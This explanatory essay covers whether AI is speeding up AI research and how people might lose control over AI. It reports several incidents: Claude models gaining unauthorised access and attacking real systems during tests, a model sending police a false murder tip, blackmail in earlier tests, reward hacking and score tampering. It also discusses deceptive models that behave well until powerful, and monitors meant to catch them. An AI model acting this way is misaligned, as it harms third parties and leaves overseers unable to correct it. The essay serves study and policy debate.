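Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimated how much AI would have to help researchers to double the pace of progress. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment. If more chips and better algorithms each normally contribute half of progress, and chips contribute no more than before, algorithms have to improve three times as fast to double the total. Cotra used a range of two to three times. Researchers also need chips for experiments, so with an elasticity of 1, their labour has to grow by the square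 of that, or four to nine times. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, and Cotra's rough answer was ten times.

On this account, the offsets that Good left out are already at work, reducing a tenfold gain to a twofold one. But Cotra assumed these offsets when calculating the tenfold figure, so that figure isn't evidence for them. The only independent support is that Anthropic's staff say AI makes them about 12 times as productive, and people are poor judges of how much AI speeds them up. In an experiment in early 2025, developers thought AI had made them about 20 percent faster, but it had made their tasks take 19 percent longer. METR (2026) tried to repeat the experiment and thought AI now probably did speed developers up, but the new data were too weak to show by how much.

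A rival explanation is that Anthropic was catching up to OpenAI. The blogger nostalgebraist argues in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's rate of progress also doubled in 2024, when AI agents were too weak to have caused it. The likely cause then was reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers and can teach it to reason through a problem before answering. Anthropic's models made no such jump in 2024 but made a similar one in late 2025, so Anthropic may have adopted the same technique later. Epoch AI had found that progress sped up on three of four measures of AI ability around the time reasoning models appeared.

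METR accepts that factors other than AI probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025, and the lower figure for all developers fits the rival explanation quite well. dprkay (2026) replotted the scores in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that they also fit a single jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by progress at 1.63 times the old rate. METR saw much more information than its critics did and is probably right that AI now contributes a good deal. The public evidence can't show whether that contribution is still growing, which is what matters for an intelligence explosion.

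### The fall in pretraining loss

OpenAI's data raise a similar problem. During pretraining, a model learns to predict text, and its *loss* measures how badly it predicts. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) gives the loss of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5 on a fixed sample of the company's own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated with a colleague that loss had fallen by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year since, about seven times as fast.

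Under the usual scaling laws, each tenfold increase in computing power removes a roughly constant fraction of the loss that training can still remove. If that fraction is 10 percent and the removable loss starts at 1, the first increase removes 0.100, the next 0.090 and the one after that 0.081. A company that increases its computing power at a steady rate should therefore see loss fall ever more slowly. Either OpenAI added computing power much faster or it found much better methods.

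The slow years before 2026 may have been the exception. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, says that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and that a model from about March 2026 combined two years of research. Loss has fallen by about 0.12 in the nine months since February. Averaged over those months and the two years before them, the fall is about 0.04 a year, or roughly twice the earlier rate instead of seven times. Mowshowitz also reports the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the way OpenAI measured loss could explain the shape of the curve, but doubts it.

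Loss also doesn't capture capability gains made after pretraining. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. The reverse seems to have happened in 2026, when loss fell much faster but capability indexes stayed on trend. METR has suggested that this gap arises because models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers, but *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (Techkoll, 2026) stresses that this is only a hypothesis.

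Pachocki published the data because he wants AI companies to agree on limits on loss and not cross each one until they can monitor their models well enough. These limits would be a deliberate offset, and companies would respond to them. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) supports shared measures and has published Anthropic's loss curve, but points out that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. Lorica notes that a company that reached the limit could put more effort into reinforcement learning instead. It could also use the waiting time to find better ways to train. Even if progress slowed, oversight might not keep up.

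### Has a limit been reached?

Forecasters may already have underestimated how much AI speeds up AI research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. If METR's main estimate is right, this was much too low. Scarce chips and harder ideas are good reasons to expect less than Good did, but progress can still accelerate while these limits slow it. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

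The opposite mistake is to assume that one doubling of the pace will lead to more. Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. The forecast depends on that condition, and a better training method, a larger model or a two-year backlog of ideas can each double the pace once without causing further doublings. METR also found that AI could not yet, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training, although researchers at Anthropic saw "signs of life".

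Anthropic's index was rising by about 29 points a year in late 2026, which implies about 15 points a year before the acceleration. A rise of about 29 points by October 2027 would fit a one-time gain, while a rise of nearly 60 would fit a compounding loop. A return to 15 would suggest the gain came from something temporary. Even a 60-point rise wouldn't prove that the loop sustains itself if Anthropic had also bought chips much faster. The index is also becoming less reliable as models approach the maximum score on its benchmarks.

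A better measure would be how much computing power a lab needs, from one year to the next, to reach a fixed level of performance. Combined with records of research hours and computing power used for experiments, it would give a direct estimate of *r*. A lab could also give some of its teams last year's AI and others the newest, with equal numbers of chips, and compare their progress to see how much the newer AI adds. Giving other teams more chips but no better AI would show how much the supply of chips limits research. Repeating this with each new model would show whether AI's contribution was growing faster than the difficulty of the research.

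METR's note calls the link from better AI to faster algorithmic progress the most uncertain part of its model, and lists data that METR would like the labs to release. Some of that data probably exists already, since METR saw estimates of algorithmic progress at Anthropic. Anthropic said it redacted such evidence because the evidence could help other developers speed up.

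## Loss of human control over AI

The faster AI improves, the less time people have to find and fix its faults. The gravest forecast about AI is that they will one day be too late, and will no longer be able to correct or stop systems that act against their interests. The usual argument for this has three steps:

1. Developers build a highly capable AI system that pursues aims they didn't intend.
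2. The system gains influence, for example over computers, money or decisions.
3. Nobody corrects it before it has enough influence to prevent correction.

The first step already happens on a small scale. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor mention a program that played a boat-racing game. It earned points for hitting targets, so it learned to circle the same ones indefinitely instead of finishing the race. Researchers call a system *misaligned* when it acts against the intent of its developer or user. The classic illustration of the second step is an imaginary AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. It seeks money and power because these help with almost any goal, and it eventually takes the resources that people need to survive.

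The third step depends on how people adjust. The paperclip maker's owner could switch it off in its first week, and governments could ban others like it. Predicting disaster from the first two steps alone ignores these responses, but they might come too late, so "people would just switch it off" is not enough reason to dismiss the argument.

### Barnett and Bensinger on society's response

In 2023 the AI forecaster Matthew Barnett argued that many stories of AI disaster assume an "inattentive humanity", a form of sleepwalk bias. In one such story, a virus made with AI's help kills about 1,000 people, and the public forgets it as quickly as an oil spill. Stefan Schubert had objected that people would react much more strongly than they do to oil spills, which they understand, because AI would be a new and poorly understood danger that grew every year.

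As evidence, Barnett cited President Biden's executive order on AI safety, a summit in Britain, a congressional hearing, and prominent scientists' warnings of extinction, all from that year and all before AI had done much harm. He expected rules to tighten as AI improved, and gave a 60 to 90 percent chance that by 2035 the United States would require sensible checks for deception in the most powerful models. He worried more about hasty, badly designed laws than about having no laws. However, President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025.

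Earlier in 2023, Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of AI disaster, had answered a similar objection from Schubert. Schubert had noticed that nine of Bensinger's ten reasons for expecting disaster were about AI and only one was about society. Bensinger replied that he was making strong claims about the technical problem and only weak ones about people. He assumed, for instance, that if fifty large companies could use a dangerous AI, at least one would. He thought public panic might delay AI by five or even twenty years, but he would still expect catastrophe if superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) came in 2055 instead of 2035.

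Some invented numbers show how much depends on the technical problem. The table gives the chance of avoiding disaster.

| | 20% chance of a strong response | 80% chance of a strong response |
|---|---|---|
| Manageable problem: a strong response works 90% of the time, a weak one 40% | 50% | 80% |
| Very hard problem: a strong response works 10% of the time, a weak one never | 2% | 8% |

Barnett's evidence supports moving from the left column to the right. That adds 30 points if the problem is manageable but only 6 if it is very hard, so Bensinger is right that an attentive society doesn't refute his argument.

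But Bensinger's argument still depends on how society adjusts, since research is also a response. His claim that twenty more years of work by well-funded and frightened researchers would not be enough is a forecast about what they will achieve. He bases it on the visible obstacles and the attempts that have failed so far, which are weak evidence about a much larger effort. He accepts that no amount of failed work can rule out a breakthrough, and he counts uncertainty about society's response among his main reasons for hope.

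### Is AI a normal technology?

Narayanan and Kapoor are more optimistic, mainly because they think people can keep capable systems from gaining much power. They expect AI to spread over decades, as electricity did, which would leave time to correct mistakes. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, disputed almost all of this in a mid-2025 reply.

Narayanan and Kapoor point out that organisations are slow to adopt AI where mistakes have serious consequences. They examined about 50 uses of software to make decisions about people, such as predicting who will commit a crime, and found that most still relied on decades-old statistical methods. When hospitals did adopt a more complex tool to detect sepsis, it missed two-thirds of cases. The AI Futures Project replies that the boldest users determine how quickly AI is adopted. It cites a study in which 76 percent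 of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and says they did so mostly without their institutions' involvement.

AI use can be limited across the economy even while some organizations give AI extensive access to their systems. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a finding that 40 percent of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. Hours of use matter for productivity, but loss of control depends more on what a system can access and change. AI companies give their own models a great deal of access. Armed forces may do the same, but Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis. The AI Futures Project considers this a serious gap because military rivalry gives governments a reason not to slow down.

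The two sides also disagree about how fast AI can improve. Narayanan and Kapoor write that self-driving cars took two decades because developers had to keep each round of testing safe, whereas a chess program could practise against itself for a few hours. The AI Futures Project answers that teenagers learn to drive in months. In its view, cars took so long because AI needs far more data than people do, and that could change. It expected AI to begin improving itself rapidly within two to ten years. Anthropic's pace of improvement doubled in 2026, which fits that forecast better than one of gradual progress, though the doubling could be a one-time gain.

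Narayanan and Kapoor make two falsifiable predictions. They don't expect AI to do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The second prediction is important for control because a system that could persuade its overseers to do anything would be very hard to oversee.

Their main argument about correction is that organisations test a system on small matters before they trust it with large ones. A robot that stole paperclips because its owner wanted them quickly would face "immediate shutdown and redesign". Engineers can also limit what a system can access, make its actions reversible, and have it stop automatically if it crosses a set threshold. The AI Futures Project agrees that such controls are useful while AI is close to human ability. It thinks they would help against a far more capable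 system about as much as ordinary web security helps against a foreign intelligence service.

Testing a system on small matters would also fail if it behaved well only until it had enough power. Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception as an engineering problem, because developers can detect it by examining a system's internals and by using other AI systems. They admit that correction has been slow in some other areas. When a self-driving car crashes, it is fairly clear whose product failed, and the car company Cruise fell behind partly because it lost its licence. But researchers still can't agree on which harms social media algorithms have caused, and regulators have been slow to act.

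Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could settle the question. The AI Futures Project compares this to early March 2020, when some people dismissed the danger of a pandemic because the case for it still rested on unproven assumptions. The comparison is a fair warning against waiting for certainty, but Narayanan and Kapoor don't recommend waiting. Both sides want transparency rules, whistleblower protections and mandatory incident reporting, all of which would help people correct faults sooner.

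### New laws and audits

In mid-2025, the AI Futures Project counted no enacted laws aimed at catastrophic misalignment, but that soon changed. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's law, which takes effect in January 2027, allows only 72 hours for reporting. Illinois has gone further and will require annual independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that six companies have agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of December 2026.

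This is early support for Barnett's forecast, since lawmakers acted before any catastrophe. But the state laws mostly require companies to disclose their own plans rather than pass a test for deception, and the six companies' promise is voluntary. The penalties are also small. New York's law covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and the largest fine for a first violation is $1 million, which is less than 0.2 percent of such a developer's annual revenue.

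### What Anthropic's incidents show about correction

On 30 July 2026 Anthropic reported that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that the company eventually found four such incidents, all in tests built by the same outside partner. The partner had told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access but had connected them to the internet by mistake. One model uploaded a malicious software package to a public site, and another attacked a real company's website in four runs.

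Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blames poor security and two faults in the models. The first is motivated reasoning, as the models saw evidence that their surroundings were real and may have explained it away. The second is recklessness, a willingness to do harm in order to finish a narrow task. Narayanan and Kapoor had expected faulty systems to fail in tests before anyone trusted them with anything important. These models did fail in tests, but the tests were connected to the real world.

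In October Anthropic disclosed another kind of incident. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) describes a test in which Claude Haiku 4.5 made up tasks for itself on random web pages and carried them out. On 18 July it reached a page about an unsolved murder, filled in the tip form, and claimed to have seen someone "matching the description", although the page contained no description. Police treated the message as spam, so it did little harm. But according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026), the police criticised Anthropic for taking two months to report it.

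The delay is more worrying than the tip. At the end of August, Anthropic wrote that it had neglected evaluations in its monitoring and had generally reviewed only a sample of the transcripts afterwards. If a company reviews one transcript in ten, it will miss a one-off incident at least nine times out of ten. The new reporting laws don't solve this, because the deadline starts only when a company learns of an incident. A false tip that police ignored is also probably too minor to require a report.

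Once Anthropic knew of these problems, it quickly paused the outside tests and built a monitor that can block a model's action before it happens, end the task and alert a person. After the police tip, it turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring worked. Openness between companies also helped, because Anthropic had begun its investigation in July only after OpenAI disclosed a similar incident.

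### Have the fixes lasted?

The Jerusalem Post reports that Claude models from Haiku 4.5 onward no longer resort to blackmail in tests, as earlier ones did. Anthropic still doesn't consider the problem solved. Haiku 4.5 also sent a false tip, so a perfect score on tests for one kind of misbehaviour is weak evidence about other kinds.

General faults have been harder to remove. Anthropic had described motivated reasoning and recklessness in reports on earlier models, and both appeared again in July. Since Claude Sonnet 3.7, the company has also struggled with *reward hacking*, in which a model finds a way to score well in training without doing the task. By early 2026 it had automated reviews for reward hacking, and in February it discarded three days of training after seeing signs of it. But the company was creating training tasks faster than it could check them. In April it stopped all changes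 to these tasks for about a month and found problems in more than 10 percent of them. Even then, human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

Suppose a company creates 1,000 training tasks a month and can check 800. After six months, it has 1,200 unchecked tasks. If development doubles in speed and the company creates 2,000 tasks a month but still checks only 800, it has 7,200 unchecked tasks after six months, six times as many. A review process that almost keeps up can therefore fall far behind when AI research accelerates.

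To test how much its checks matter, Anthropic also trained a model on 80 flawed tasks of the kind it tries to remove, then placed it in simulated security tests. The model attacked simulated systems and tampered with its own scoring, while Anthropic's public models did nothing as bad in the same tests. This is decent evidence that cleaning up training prevents some serious misbehaviour. It is weaker evidence that the public models are safe, because some of Anthropic's models had already attacked real systems. The UK AI Security Institute's *Investigating models for misalignment* calls tests for misalignment "still nascent", since they have to show what a model will do, not just what it can do.

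Companies and lawmakers respond to small failures and have fixed specific faults, but detection has been slow and the deeper faults keep returning. Anthropic reassigned about 150 product engineers to security and related work in the spring, which shows that a company will give up some product work for safety. It also wants the whole industry to agree on a verifiable way to control the pace of development. Without such an agreement, any company that slows down alone risks falling behind its rivals.

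### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose control even if every AI system does what its user asks, unlike the disobedient systems discussed so far. It argues that governments and companies serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because these institutions need people to function. A state needs taxpayers, officials, soldiers and citizens who mostly obey the law willingly. If AI can do the work, fund the government and staff the police, the state has less reason to care what its citizens want.

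Suppose a government raises 80 percent of its revenue from people's work and 20 percent from AI companies. If it treats its citizens so badly that they produce a quarter less, it loses 20 percent of its revenue. If the shares are reversed, it loses only 5 percent. Kulveit and colleagues point to governments funded by oil, which often depend less on their citizens and listen to them less. Soldiers' refusal to fire on a crowd has also been a last defence against tyranny, and an automated army might not refuse.

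The theory is especially important for anyone who expects people to correct AI's harms, because gradual disempowerment would weaken the groups that have to correct them. After the weavers' time, British workers gained from new machines partly through unions and the vote, and they had leverage because factories and the state needed them.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that using one institution to restrain another moves the problem from one to the other. If AI takes people's jobs, for instance, the state can tax AI companies and pay everyone an income, but people who depend on the state for their income have less power over it. Companies that profit from AI can also use their money to influence laws and public opinion, as the tobacco industry did for decades.

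"Gradual Disempowerment" suggests measuring how much influence people still have, requiring human oversight of important decisions, and taxing AI revenue. According to the paper, limits on AI's influence would probably serve mostly as stopgaps, because each one gives up some economic value and so rewards whoever gets around it. A country that refuses to adopt AI may also lose power to one that does. The paper says that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the gradual loss of human influence.

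### Would people let it happen?

Jedlička (2026) argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that scenarios of gradual disempowerment include the feedback that worsens it but leave out the feedback that would slow it, such as protest, strikes and political conflict. Nearly the same complaint applies to many failed forecasts. Film and television writers have already gone on strike over AI. The workers AI threatens are often skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise than the textile workers who broke machines in 1811. Jedlička also doubts that the loss of human influence would be the same everywhere, because the European Union, China and the United States have very different laws and institutions.

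Kulveit and colleagues considered resistance but thought AI-assisted surveillance and policing could stop it. Timing is therefore crucial, because people have the most power to resist while employers and governments still need them, which is also when they have the least reason to. The machine-breakers are a discouraging precedent, since they failed to stop the power loom. Jedlička doesn't promise that resistance would end well, and expects that fear of AI could itself cause serious conflict. Resistance might therefore prevent disempowerment but still do great harm.

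The link between taxes and political power is also looser than the theory implies. Pensioners pay relatively little tax on work, yet governments try hard not to upset them because they vote. Norway became rich from oil and remained a democracy, probably because it had strong democratic institutions before it found oil. Countries that protect such institutions before AI does most of the work may keep them afterwards. But Norway still needs its citizens as workers, officials and soldiers, so its example doesn't show what happens when a state no longer needs its citizens for anything.

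Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to remain necessary, because more and more jobs will consist of directing and checking AI. They also expect poorly controlled systems to make too many mistakes to be profitable. This is plausible as long as people catch errors that machines miss. If they stop catching them, a company that keeps employing them will have higher costs than one that doesn't. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that having a person approve every decision tends to become a formality or lose out to a less safe method.

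*Matthew Barnett's Shortform* raises a different objection, that even misaligned AI might leave people better off by trading with them for their property and services. People who own land or shares might do well. For everyone else, the gains from trade may be too small to live on, just as wages may be once machines can do every task. Trade also protects people only while something stops the stronger side from taking what it wants.

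Kulveit and colleagues give no date, which makes their theory hard to test. They quote a much bolder forecast by the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who saw a 50 percent chance that people would gradually hand control to AI in a way that led to extinction, most likely between 2030 and 2040. Labour's share of national income, which has stayed near 60 percent in the United States for over a century, would be a useful sign for the weaker claim. A large and lasting fall would support the theory if governments also became less responsive to voters, but would count strongly against it if voters kept their influence.

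### Four versions of losing control

The chance of timely correction differs greatly between versions of the forecast.

| Version | Visible early? | Speed | Reversible? | Do systems hide their faults? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reckless systems, as in the 2026 tests | Yes, if someone looks | Minutes to act, weeks to detect | Usually | Not necessarily |
| Companies or armies keep using systems they know are faulty | Yes | Months or years | At first | Not necessarily |
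| Gradual disempowerment | Partly, but growth may mask it | Years or decades | Less so over time | No need to |
| A system behaves well until it has enough power | Perhaps not | Slow, then sudden | Probably not | Yes |

People are most likely to correct reckless systems, because each failure leaves a record and gives somebody a reason to act. More complete monitoring would help a great deal. When each company or country waits for the others to slow down, people can see the problem, but correcting it depends on agreements that don't yet exist.

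Gradual disempowerment leaves more time to respond, but there may never be a single event that makes people act. A government may see growth as success if its citizens are getting richer, even as they lose influence. Fixing individual models would do little to prevent gradual disempowerment. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) places much of the prevention outside AI companies, in how societies use AI and whether they meet people's basic needs.

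Concealment is the hardest case for anyone who relies on correction, because a safe system and a deceptive one would both behave well for a long time. If five dangerous hidden faults arise and developers have a 90 percent chance of catching each one, their chance of catching all five is 59 percent. They could learn from missing a fault in a reckless system, but after missing one in a deceptive system they might not get another chance to correct it.

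Developers can improve those odds by examining how models work inside, as Narayanan and Kapoor suggest, and by not teaching them to hide their reasoning. Anthropic therefore tries to avoid training models on their written reasoning, but found in the spring that some training runs had done so by accident. It has since added safeguards. Staff found the mistake because they were looking for it, and no one yet knows how well such checks would work on a system capable enough to look for the checks itself.
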